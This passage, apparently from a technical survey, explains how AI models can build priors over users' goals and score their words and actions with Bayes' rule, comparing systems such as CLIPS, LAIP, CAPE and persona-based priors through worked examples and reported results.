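Part of the disagreement comes from what the prior probability is taken to mean. For Bayes' rule, it should be how often people who make this request want each thing. A language model learns from text, so its probabilities start out closer to how often people write about each thing, which favours cloud storage in the photo example. Further training to be helpful and careful then pushes those probabilities towards whatever makes good advice. Such a model might put 90% on archiving because it is the safe recommendation, even if one user in five wants the photos deleted.

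### The probability of the wording

One option is to multiply the model's token probabilities for the sentence that describes the goal. This penalises longer descriptions. If every word has a probability of 0.3, "Delete all old photos" gets 0.0081 and "Move the old photos to the cloud" gets 0.0002. Deletion is rated 37 times as probable because its description is three words shorter. Averaging over the words removes the penalty, but the averages are no longer probabilities of the goals.

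Synonyms cause a subtler problem, which *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named and described. "Computer" and "PC" mean the same thing, but a language model divides its probability between them, so a correct answer can get a lower probability than a wrong one that has fewer synonyms. The paper corrects for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability given only the general context of the task.

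The correction suits quizzes, where the popularity of a phrase is a nuisance. For a prior it removes too much. Write $u$ for the user's request and $g$ for a goal. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(g \mid u)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(u \mid g)}{P(u)},$$

and the right-hand side is the likelihood of the request, up to a constant that is the same for every goal. Dividing out the popularity of the phrase therefore also divides out how common the goal is, which is what the prior was meant to capture.

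*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which synonyms can't change which option ranks first. The condition holds if all the strings outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "archive" has probability 0.6, "remove duplicates" has 0.2 and all other strings together have 0.2. Archiving ranks first whatever the other strings mean. But Bayes' rule also uses the ratio of the two goals' probabilities, which could be anything from 1.5 to 1 (if the other strings all mean removing duplicates) to 4 to 1 (if they all mean archiving).

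### Counting samples, or counting each entry once

A system can also sample goals from the model many times and count how often each one appears. Merging paraphrases before counting handles synonyms if the merging is accurate. The counts estimate the model's proposal distribution, so using them as a prior assumes that the model proposes goals as often as people have them. The counts also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's outputs are. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three one-token labels, halving the temperature changes these to about 66%, 24% and 11%, although nothing about users has changed. Rare goals also need many samples, because a goal with a probability of 1% is absent from 100 samples more than a third of the time.

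The simplest choice is to give every entry on the list the same weight, as BED-LLM does with the candidates that pass its filter. This is reasonable when the entries are naturally separate, like ten products in a shop. When the entries are sentences describing goals, the prior depends on how finely the model divided up the possibilities. If the model lists goal A of the photo example twice, as "move the old photos to the cloud" and "back up the old photos online and take them off the phone", goal A gets twice the prior probability of a goal listed once.

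| | A listed once | A listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on A (archive) | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Prior on B (remove duplicates) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Prior on C (delete all) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Expected reward of archiving | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| Expected reward of removing duplicates | 2.67 | 0.75 |

The extra paraphrase adds no information about the user, but with the payoffs given earlier, it changes the best action from removing duplicates to archiving.

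### Stated percentages

Another approach is to ask the model for a percentage. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, chose this as a practical compromise for their system, since repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and many leading models don't expose their token probabilities. They warn that the answers may be poorly calibrated and sensitive to the prompt's wording.

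The percentages may also contradict one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers in ways that should give zero, for example

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0.$$

Combinations of the models' probability estimates that should have equaled zero deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's do. Combinations with more added than subtracted terms came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of extra added terms. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

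Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model of human judgment in which each stated probability is pulled towards one half. If $\theta$ is the underlying probability, the average stated one is

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of imagined examples behind the judgment and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull. For a prior over a long list of goals, this is a serious distortion. Take $N = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ (values chosen for illustration). A goal at 50% stays at 50%, but a goal at 1% becomes 9%. If one goal really has 50% and fifty others have 1% each, the stated numbers add up to more than 500%, and after rescaling the leading goal has less than 10%.

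Prompting for the whole distribution at once, with an instruction that it add up to 100%, avoids that particular failure. It doesn't guarantee that the numbers agree with the model's other judgments. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests this on seven frontier models, using the law of total probability:

$$P(E) = \sum_z P(E \mid z)\,P(z).$$

In the photo example, $E$ might be "the user objects if the assistant deletes the photos", and $z$ the user's goal. The model's direct estimate of $E$ should equal the average of its estimates under A, B and C, weighted by its prior. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items, did not depend on how long a model reasoned, and was a sign that the model was wrong about the item. A designer could therefore use such a check to find suspect priors without knowing what users really want. Passing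 it proves little, because a prior of one third on each goal is perfectly coherent too. (Whether a model's beliefs stay coherent as a conversation goes on is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### Distributions elicited by prompt

When candidate goals are feature weights, the prior has to cover a continuous range. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, prompted a model for its best guess of each weight's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To reduce the dependence on wording, they had a language model rephrase two parts of the prompt ten times each, which gave 100 combinations, and then mixed the answers:

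$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve and the random mixing weights $\pi_k$ add up to one. Disagreement between phrasings then widens the prior. If half the prompts return a mean of 1 and half a mean of −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, an equal mixture has two humps and a standard deviation of about 1.1. An error common to all 100 phrasings stays in, of course.

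Capstick and colleagues tested the method on medical prediction, so their results bear only indirectly on preferences. Their most convincing test used 371 labelled days of data from 78 people with dementia, some of whom had urinary tract infections. The data were private, so the models can't have memorised them. With a prior from a language model, a simple linear classifier reached the same peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard bell curve centred on zero. On heart disease, GPT-3.5 mostly returned that bell curve and so added nothing, while GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model gave much better priors.

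Unlike OPEN's prior, one elicited this way also captures direction. It could encode that most readers dislike clickbait, for instance.

In *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025), a language model takes an informal description of a problem and writes many complete Bayesian models, each with its own variables and priors. A program runs inference on each model and takes a weighted average of the results, so the answer doesn't depend on one prior alone.

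### Whose preferences the numbers describe

The prior that a model states may differ from the one it uses. Capstick and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 make predictions directly, and worked out the weights that those predictions implied. The stated and implied priors differed by 0.15 to 0.39 on five datasets, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the maximum difference. The implied priors were often centred near zero. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model contains knowledge that it doesn't use when predicting.

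Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a method from psychology to look for the implicit prior. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction for the next prompt. They ran 100 separate chains of 12 rounds each. If the model samples each answer from a Bayesian posterior, and the program generates data the way the model assumes, the influence of the starting age fades and the distribution of predictions converges to the model's prior.

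The recovered priors looked much like human ones, although Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human data are available only as published plots. A prior that matches people's implicit beliefs can still be a poor guide to actual frequencies. In a coin-flipping version of the task, GPT-4's prior was U-shaped, implying that most coins land nearly always heads or nearly always tails. People show the same pattern in this task, but real coins don't behave this way.

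The method's assumptions may also not hold. Capstick and colleagues could check whether GPT-3.5's direct predictions fit Bayes' rule on two datasets, and the predictions fit on only one. The method also assumes that models sample their answers, because a chain of best guesses need not converge to the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the method for models that settle on one answer instead. Applying the method to goals would add another problem, because a language model would probably have to generate the remarks that lead from one goal to the next, and its errors would affect the recovered prior.

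For preferences, the more relevant test is whether a model reproduces the spread of answers in a population. In their review, Wang and colleagues conclude that models prompted to play described people capture real differences between groups, but with distortions from the training data. The studies they cite include Li and colleagues (2025), who call generated personas "a promise with a catch", and Peng and colleagues (2026), who liken digital copies of people to funhouse mirrors. Such distortions matter more for a prior than for a single prediction, because a model can correctly name the most common wish and still give far too little weight to other wishes.

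### Priors from other people's data

One alternative is to take the prior from records of what other people wanted. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the style of an assistant's answers. Its system, CAPE, learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions. CAPE asks a new user five questions, updates its belief after each answer, and predicts the preferences it didn't ask about. GPT-4.1 then writes a response to fit the predicted profile.

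Bose and colleagues evaluated CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 100 problems per domain and 50 simulated users per problem. They trained it on 80% of the problems and tested it on the rest. CAPE tracked 15 possible preferences for each problem, of which a typical user cared about two to four. In the table, a response written with no knowledge of the user scores 0, and one written from the user's full profile scores 100.

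| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM (same model, trained for general interaction) | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Same model, trained by reinforcement learning to elicit preferences | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
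| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

The population average, which asks no questions, scored a mean of 75.5 across the four domains and beat the reinforcement-learning system in three of them. CAPE's five questions raised the mean to 80.8. Most of the benefit came from the prior. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked, whereas picking questions at random lowered the score by only about 0.01 on the judge's five-point scale.

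The low scores for prompting are weak evidence against language-model priors in general. The prompted model was small and did not have access to the profiles that CAPE and the population average learned from. The population also consists of invented people, and the test users come from the same source as the training profiles. A company that fitted such a prior to last year's customers would face a mismatch with its new customers, which this experiment cannot measure.

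*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its investment adviser's preference dimensions and prior on a national survey of American investors. The adviser gives each new user the prior of the investor segment they most resemble, but does not use it during the opening questions, to avoid biasing which preferences it discovers. In simulations, GUIDE's early recommendations were better than those of OPEN and of systems that relied on a language model alone, though its mix of question types made later recommendations less stable.

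### Personas as candidate goals

Wang and colleagues combine generated answers with real data. Their candidate set is a list of 2,058 personas, each describing a real American who had answered more than 500 questions for an earlier project. For every persona and every survey question, GPT-5-mini states how probable each of four answers would be. A new user starts out as an unknown member of this list. Each answer raises the weight of the personas likely to have given it, and the prediction for a question $x$ that the system hasn't asked is a weighted average over the personas:

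$$P(Y_x = k \mid \text{answers}) = \sum_{\theta} \mu_{\theta,x,k}\; P(\theta \mid \text{answers}),$$

where $\mu_{\theta,x,k}$ is the stated probability that persona $\theta$ gives answer $k$.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 91 questions from an international survey of values. The system could ask up to 86 of them and had to predict the answers to the other five. The prior over personas came from more than 70,000 real respondents, not from the language model. The researchers chose the weights that made those people's answers most probable, then tested the fitted prior on 17,692 others. They compared the system with adaptive testing, the standard method behind many computerised exams. The adaptive test learned the properties of every question from the same 70,000 people.

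The table converts their scores into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each method gave to users' actual answers. Giving all four options equal probability would result in 25%.

| Method | 5 questions | 20 questions | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, questions chosen for each user | 36.1% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| Personas, same questions for everyone | 35.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Adaptive testing, best version at 5 and 20 questions | 35.2% | 36.2% | 36.6% |

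The personas did better at every length, but only by about one percentage point. Their practical advantage is that they can handle a new question immediately, whereas adaptive testing first needs many people to answer it. It is less clear how much the language model contributes, because no reported variation replaces the fitted weights with ones that use no survey data.

GPT-5-mini's estimates of how much a given persona's answers would vary were useful without adjustment, at least for these questions. When Wang and colleagues replaced each stated distribution with the single most likely answer plus 10% noise, predictions after 50 questions chosen for each user were worse than guessing. Making the stated distributions sharper or flatter generally made predictions worse too.

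### When evidence corrects a bad prior

A few answers may not be enough to outweigh a very low prior, though people who use Bayesian methods often worry little about the prior because enough evidence should overwhelm it. Suppose every answer is three times as probable under the true goal as under the others, so that each answer triples the odds on the true goal. A goal with a prior of 0.2 then needs four answers to pass 90%, and one with a prior of 0.05 needs five, so a fourfold error in the prior adds only one question. But a goal with a prior of 0.001 needs nine answers, and an assistant that stops after five, as CAPE does, would leave it at 20%. This puts users with unusual wishes at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues point out that if a list of personas underrepresents a group, the prior will systematically give its members low probability and predict their answers badly.

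If a listed goal has a prior of exactly zero, no evidence can raise its probability, just as if it were missing from the list. A model can assign zero by accident when it rounds down a small percentage. Mixing a little uniform weight into the prior prevents this. If 5% of the photo prior is uniform, every listed goal starts with at least 1.7%, and six answers of the same strength would bring it past 90%.

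More evidence also doesn't help distinguish goals that predict the same answers, and it can make predictions worse if the likelihoods are wrong. With artificial users generated from the personas themselves, Wang and colleagues' predictions kept improving up to all 86 questions. With real users, predictions with the fixed list were best at around 20 questions and then got worse. They attribute this to the mismatch between the personas and real people. The assumption that a persona's answers are independent probably also contributes, because if two questions about religion measure nearly the same attitude, the system counts that attitude twice.

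An overconfident prior can also prevent the evidence from arriving at all, since an assistant that is already sure has little reason to ask.

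## Scoring what the person says and does

Once a person has said or done something, the assistant needs the likelihood of that utterance or action under each candidate goal. How hard this is to compute depends largely on how many other things the person could have said or done. Someone in a corridor can step in four directions, and someone answering a yes-or-no question has two main replies, but someone asking for help can choose from more sentences than anyone could list.

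### Actions, answers and utterances

For physical actions, planners commonly use the Boltzmann model, the formula from the test for a poor fit, in which better actions are exponentially more probable. Suppose a person who wants to reach the kitchen can step only left, which leaves five more steps, or right, which leaves seven. If $\lambda$ is 1, left is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as right, so the person goes left 88% of the time. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, that drops to 62%. If $\lambda$ is 4, a step to the right has a probability of 0.03%, so one absent-minded step that way would almost rule out the kitchen as the goal. The planner computes the step counts from a map, so the designer needs data on people's behaviour only to set $\lambda$.

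The formula also depends on what else the person could have chosen. If the only café in town serves nothing but soup, everyone who eats there orders soup. The order has probability 1 under every preference, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

Questions also have a short list of possible answers. Suppose the assistant asks the photo user, "Will you want to look at these photos again?" Given a description of each goal, a language model might put the probability of "yes" at 0.95 under A (archive) and B (remove duplicates), and at 0.1 under C (delete all). A "yes" changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.609, 0.365 and 0.026. The web-shopping system by Piriyakulkij and colleagues uses a verdict of 0 or 1 instead of a probability. A verdict of 0 would rule out goal C for good, even if the user had misread the question.

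A planner can't score open-ended remarks such as "I need the space today", because there is no short list of possible remarks and no map to plan over. A language model can score them based on how people tend to write, without reference to costs or to what would help the person. But when a score looks wrong, the designer has no calculation to check.

### From a goal to a sentence in CLIPS

CLIPS, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is a system that helps a partner with puzzles and chores. It combines the two kinds of score and uses the language model for very little. In its gridworld, Doors, Keys & Gems, a human wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block the way to many of them. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. A robot can fetch keys and unlock doors but cannot pick up gems.

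A language model would find it hard to say how probable "Can you pass me the red key?" is for someone who wants the yellow gem, because the answer depends on the layout of the maze. CLIPS therefore models the human as producing the sentence in five steps:

1. **Goal.** The human has one of the four gems in mind, each with equal prior probability.
2. **Joint plan.** The human plans for both players, and expects the robot to do its part.
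3. **Salient actions.** From the next steps of the plan, CLIPS keeps only those worth mentioning, such as picking up a key, handing it over or unlocking a door.
4. **Command.** The human selects up to three of these actions at random (up to four in the household tasks). CLIPS replaces the names of objects with descriptions, so "hand me key 2" becomes "hand me a key that is red".
5. **Utterance.** A language model turns the command into an English sentence. Its prompt contains 18 examples of such translations, or 12 for the household tasks.

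For the second step, a planner estimates $Q_g(s, a^H, a^R)$, the expected cost of reaching goal $g$ if the two players take actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ in state $s$. The probability of a pair of actions is the Boltzmann model again, with a minus sign because lower costs are better:

$$\pi_g(a^H, a^R \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, Q_g(s, a^H, a^R)\big).$$

The language model appears only in the last step, where it supplies $P(u \mid c)$, the probability of utterance $u$ given command $c$. Since CLIPS hears the sentence but not the command behind it, it adds up all the commands that the plan could have produced:

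$$P(u \mid s, \pi_g) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid s, \pi_g).$$

In an invented example, the plan for the yellow gem has two salient actions, handing over a red key and unlocking a blue door, so there are three equally probable commands, one for the key, one for the door and one for both. The language model gives "Can you pass me the red key?" a probability of 0.03 under the first command, 0.0001 under the second and 0.002 under the third, for an average of 0.0107. The plan for the green gem needs a yellow key, and the probabilities of the same request under its three commands are 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.0001, for an average of 0.00017. The request therefore multiplies the odds of the yellow gem over the green one by about 64.

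The third command matters because people often ask for only part of what they need. In one test problem, the human asks for one red key although the red gem requires two. CLIPS finds that the request fits the two-key plan and fetches both. In another, the human asks for "the red key" when the maze has three. The sentence fits every goal that needs a red key, and the human's movements show which goal they have.

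CLIPS also considers four sets of action costs in the gridworld to allow for people who prefer to do less of the work. Such a person might ask the robot to fetch a key even though the person is closer to it. In CLIPS, the human speaks with a fixed probability at every step, whatever the goal, so silence carries no information about the goal. A real person who says nothing after watching the robot pick up the wrong key would be harder to model.

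### Leaving out the assistant's own actions

The joint plan includes the robot's actions, and an outside observer watching both players should use them as evidence of the human's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the robot itself should not, because it chose those actions without knowing the goal.

Suppose two goals are equally probable. Under one, the joint plan has the robot fetching a key, and the robot would wait on any given turn with a probability of only 0.1. Under the other, the human needs no help, and the robot would wait with a probability of 0.9. The robot waits for three turns because it is undecided. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, the second goal becomes $0.9^3 / 0.1^3 = 729$ times as probable as the first. The robot is now almost certain that nobody needs its help, so it goes on waiting. (These numbers are invented too, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe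 this failure and say that earlier work on cooperative inference used the formula that can cause it.)

CLIPS avoids the problem with the *do-operator*, a notation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Writing $\mathrm{do}(a^R)$ means that someone set the robot's action from outside the model, so the action reveals nothing about its usual causes. The belief after $T$ steps is then

$$P\big(g \mid s_{1:T}, u_{1:T}, a^H_{1:T}, \mathrm{do}(a^R_{1:T})\big) \propto P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)\, P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi_g),$$

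leaving out factors that are the same for every goal. For an outside observer, the last factor would be $P(a^H_t, a^R_t \mid s_t, \pi_g)$. The human's response to what the robot did still counts, through later values of $a^H_t$ and $u_t$.

Conversation creates the same risk. If a language model ranks goals by reading the whole transcript, an assistant's remark such as "I'll move these to the cloud, then" may raise the score of archiving even though the user has added nothing. GOOD ranks goals from the transcript without an explicit step that separates the assistant's words from the user's.

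### What the experiments found

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and 25 household problems in the VirtualHome simulator. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that the table needs three of each. The researchers also had 100 people each judge 15 of the gridworld problems, giving 50 judgments per problem.

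| Method | Probability on true goal, gridworld | Probability on true goal, household | Correlation with people's goal judgments, gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.67 | – | – |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | 0.10 |

In the gridworld, actions alone were little better than a blind guess among four gems, which would score 0.25, but adding them to the language raised the score from 0.55 to 0.74. A request narrows the goals to those that need, say, a red key, and a few steps in one direction then help distinguish the goals that remain. No method could reach a score of 1, because some problems fit several goals equally well.

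CLIPS also gave better help. In the gridworld, 97% of the keys and doors it chose were right, and it found 97% of the right ones. People scored 83% and 85% on the same measures. The better version of a system that took each instruction literally, without modelling the goal, scored 65% and 54%. The other automated methods that produced full plans needed 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS.

The model's lead over people is less impressive than it looks. The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.05, and the participants ticked every gem they thought likely instead of stating probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also designed the problems themselves, drawing on exploratory studies of how people communicate. The comparison with the language-only and actions-only versions is more convincing because these used the same planner and problems.

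GPT-4V's score is weak evidence about today's language models. The version tested was a preview from November 2023, and it received only the final frame of each animation and had to name a single gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that it often misread the picture, for example by inventing labels or missing which gems were behind which doors.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer comparison. Its system, LIRAS, uses a language model to write the rules of the environment and a model of the person as code, then runs Bayesian inference on that code. On 30 two-player mazes from the same family, LIRAS's judgments correlated with people's at 0.78. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, working directly from the pictures and instructions, reached 0.81, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model used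 in LIRAS. The correlation between two halves of the human sample was 0.73, so o3 and LIRAS agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The explicit likelihood still helped when the rules were unusual. When each key could open any number of doors, o3's correlation dropped to 0.52 while LIRAS stayed at 0.75. In a task about a student choosing between food trucks, some of which were out of sight, o3 scored 0.52 on the student's beliefs and 0.45 on desires, while LIRAS scored 0.80 and 0.75. These figures are correlations with human judgments, so they can't be compared with the 0.74 for CLIPS. o3's successors may have closed the gap.

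### A language model in place of the planner

Many everyday actions have no map from which a planner could compute costs, but a language model can be used to estimate how likely each action is. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) notes that a language model's likelihoods can approximate the action probabilities in this kind of inference. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) built LAIP, which prompts a language model separately for each candidate goal to estimate the probability of each available action, then applies Bayes' rule in ordinary code.

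In the main test of LAIP, a person looks for lunch in a set of rooms. A Chinese restaurant is visible from the start. The person walks past it to a room where they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible inference is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. With GPT-4o and 20 candidate preferences, LAIP assigned that ordering a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o assigned it 1.2% when asked directly, and 11.9% when a single prompt took it through LAIP's steps. Two other prompting methods became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, which fits what the person ate but doesn't explain why they first walked past the Chinese restaurant. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, LAIP assigned the same ordering only 0.3%.

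Gelpí and colleagues also compared LAIP with an exact Bayesian model of the task on ten routes. When GPT-4o supplied the likelihoods, the correlation between the two was 0.94. It was at least 0.546 for all seven language models tested, some of them small. This suggests that the models could judge single actions reasonably well, at least in a small world whose rules were stated in the prompt.

The results were more mixed on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for things in a flat. LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the goal questions correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. An earlier hybrid, which used a small fine-tuned model and a symbolic planner, scored 61.7%. But LAIP's overall lead over the hybrid came from one of the four question types, questions about goals after a person's beliefs had changed. LAIP scored 80.4% on these and the hybrid 30.7%. When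 the person held a false belief, LAIP scored 46.6% and the hybrid 68.0%.

For open-ended situations, LAIP also has to generate a list of possible actions. In a small demonstration, it listed six things a colleague named Alice might choose to eat, estimated their probabilities under each of 20 preferences, and then measured how similar Alice's actual choice was to each of the six. Alice ate plain food when she was ill or had few options, and Thai food once. LAIP assigned 37.1% probability to her true preference for Thai and Indian food. The direct prompt produced a probability of only 4.7% for that preference and the conclusion that she mostly liked plain or comfort food. Matching by similarity is risky because a crude measure could treat "Delete the photos" and "Don't delete the photos" as nearly the same action, since they share most of their words.

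### Why CLIPS uses base models

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text, without the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. CLIPS used two of OpenAI's base models, Curie for the gridworld and davinci-002 for the household tasks. Models trained on instructions or human preferences can become overconfident and put nearly all their probability on a few phrasings, which makes them poor likelihoods even though they may write excellent requests. If such a model would nearly always write "Could you please hand me the red key?", then "pass me that red one" gets a negligible probability under every command, and incidental differences in wording can produce enormous likelihood ratios between goals.

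The literal system used for comparison, by contrast, needed a model with sharper probabilities, because it had to choose among many more commands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that an instruction-trained model, text-davinci-002, concentrated the probability on the intuitively correct ones. After OpenAI withdrew that model, the researchers imitated it by running davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5. OpenAI also withdrew Curie, so nobody can now reproduce the gridworld results exactly.

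### When only the ratios matter

Even a base model gives only a rough estimate of how often a real person would say a particular sentence. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) say in *Language and Experience* that this inaccuracy need not matter, because Bayes' rule depends only on the relative likelihoods of the candidates. The photo example shows when this is true. This time, the remark "I need the space today" has invented likelihoods of 0.2 under A, 0.3 under B and 0.5 under C.

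| | A: archive | B: duplicates | C: delete all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Belief with likelihoods 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| All three likelihoods ten times too low | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.345 |
| Only A's likelihood three times too high | 0.612 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
| Correct likelihoods, raised to the power 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Correct likelihoods, remark counted twice | 0.206 | 0.278 | 0.515 |

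If the language model underestimates the probability of the remark by the same factor under every goal, the error cancels. Many real errors are roughly like this. If the model was trained on little text about phone storage, or gives a low probability to the user's spelling, it will probably be wrong by a similar factor under all three goals. But if it overestimates the probability of the remark under A alone, a near tie becomes a clear lead for archiving.

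An error of that size is easy to make, because a sentence's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the description of one goal makes each token 10% too probable, a 12-token remark comes out $1.1^{12}$, or about 3.1, times too probable. The wording of a description could cause this, because language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. Describing goal C as "free up space by deleting all the old photos" would favour C whenever the user says "space", whatever the user wants. Writing all the descriptions in the same style and at the same length reduces this effect, as does averaging over several phrasings of each.

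Experiments by Colas and colleagues give some evidence that the ratios become less accurate in practice. Their system learns the rules of simple video games, such as which squares are deadly, by playing and by reading advice from a previous player. Each candidate is a full set of game rules rather than a person's goal. To score a candidate, the system includes it in a prompt that asks Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, for advice to the next player. The likelihood is the probability that the model would write exactly the advice the system has read.

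The researchers scored learning from 0 to 1, based on the levels completed and how quickly they were completed. Advice from people raised the system's score by 0.04, and advice from its own language model raised it by 0.088. People gained 0.12 from human advice and 0.15 from the model's, a difference that was not significant. The system had difficulty with human advice partly because people often left out rules they had discovered. But even when the system wrote advice based on what human players had experienced, other copies of the system learned more from it than from the people's own messages. Colas and colleagues attribute this to style, since people wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which another person understands at once but the system found hard to interpret.

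The system used the language model to propose rules as well as to score them. Without those proposals, its score fell by 0.058 but was still 0.030 higher than with no advice. By those figures, the likelihood, which scores the advice, accounted for only about a third of the gain.

If a bad predictor of speech can still be good at inferring goals, a good predictor can also be bad at it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove this with a small example. Goal 1 produces signal $x_1$ or $x_2$, and goal 2 produces $x_2$ or $x_3$, so only $x_2$ is ambiguous. In their nine observations, $x_2$ occurs once under goal 1 and twice under goal 2. One model of the human makes the nine observations four times as probable as another does, mainly because it is right about how often goal 2 produces $x_3$. But it treats $x_2$ as equally likely under both goals, and so learns nothing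 from it. The other model gets the frequencies under goal 2 wrong but has the ratio for $x_2$ right. It gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the better predictor. (The printed proof cubes a factor of 2/3 that should be squared.)

A designer who picks a language model because it predicts users' sentences well may therefore pick the wrong one. A better test would measure how much probability each model assigns to the user's goal in conversations where that goal is known.

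### Softening the scores and avoiding double counting

One protection against unreliable scores is *tempering*, which raises each likelihood to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(g) \propto P(e_t \mid g)^{\alpha}\; b_{t-1}(g).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary rule, and at $\alpha = 0$ the evidence has no effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the remark about space moves the belief only to 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. The threefold error in A's likelihood shrinks to a factor of 1.7, which raises A from 0.42 to 0.56. Without tempering, the error raises A from 0.345 to 0.61.

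This discount also applies to sound evidence, so someone who really does want the photos deleted has to say more before the assistant believes it. The theory doesn't set $\alpha$, so a designer would have to fit it to past conversations, choosing a value at which goals given 80% probability turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Running a language model at a temperature of 0.5, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did for their literal system, has the opposite effect because it squares each token's probability before rescaling, which makes differences larger.

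Scoring is harder to get right when the evidence includes both words and actions. In the Boltzmann model, $\lambda$ controls how much an action counts, and CLIPS averages over 33 values of it, from 1/8 to 32. CLIPS has no similar control for language, so a long sentence could outweigh several clear actions because it contains more tokens whose probabilities can differ between goals.

Repetition is a separate problem. Suppose the photo user says "I need the space today" and, a minute later, "I really do need the space." If the system scores both remarks as independent evidence, C rises to 52%, and a third such remark raises it to 67%, although the user has given only one reason. Tempering with $\alpha = 0.5$ cancels one exact repetition, because two square roots multiply back to the original likelihood, but it also halves the weight of two independent remarks.

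Bayes' rule already handles repetition better, because its likelihood depends on everything that came earlier. Once the user has mentioned the space, a second mention is fairly probable under every goal, so it should change the belief very little. A system can approximate this by including the earlier conversation in the prompt when it scores the new remark. In CLIPS, by contrast, the probability of an utterance depends only on the current state and the plan, so if a person asks twice for the same key and nothing else changes, the requests count as two pieces of evidence. Under the full likelihood, some repetitions could still be informative. For example, if the assistant has just proposed archiving and the user says for the third time that the space matters, the user may be objecting to the proposal.

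### Literal and pedagogic speakers

All these likelihoods assume something about how the person expects the assistant to interpret their words and actions. Milli and Dragan call a human *literal* if she simply pursues her goal, and *pedagogic* if she acts so that an observer can learn the goal. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

In their illustration, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass, to show that it is allowed. When the human takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed from one half to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is teaching, lowers it to zero. If the human wasn't teaching, that conclusion is much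 too strong.

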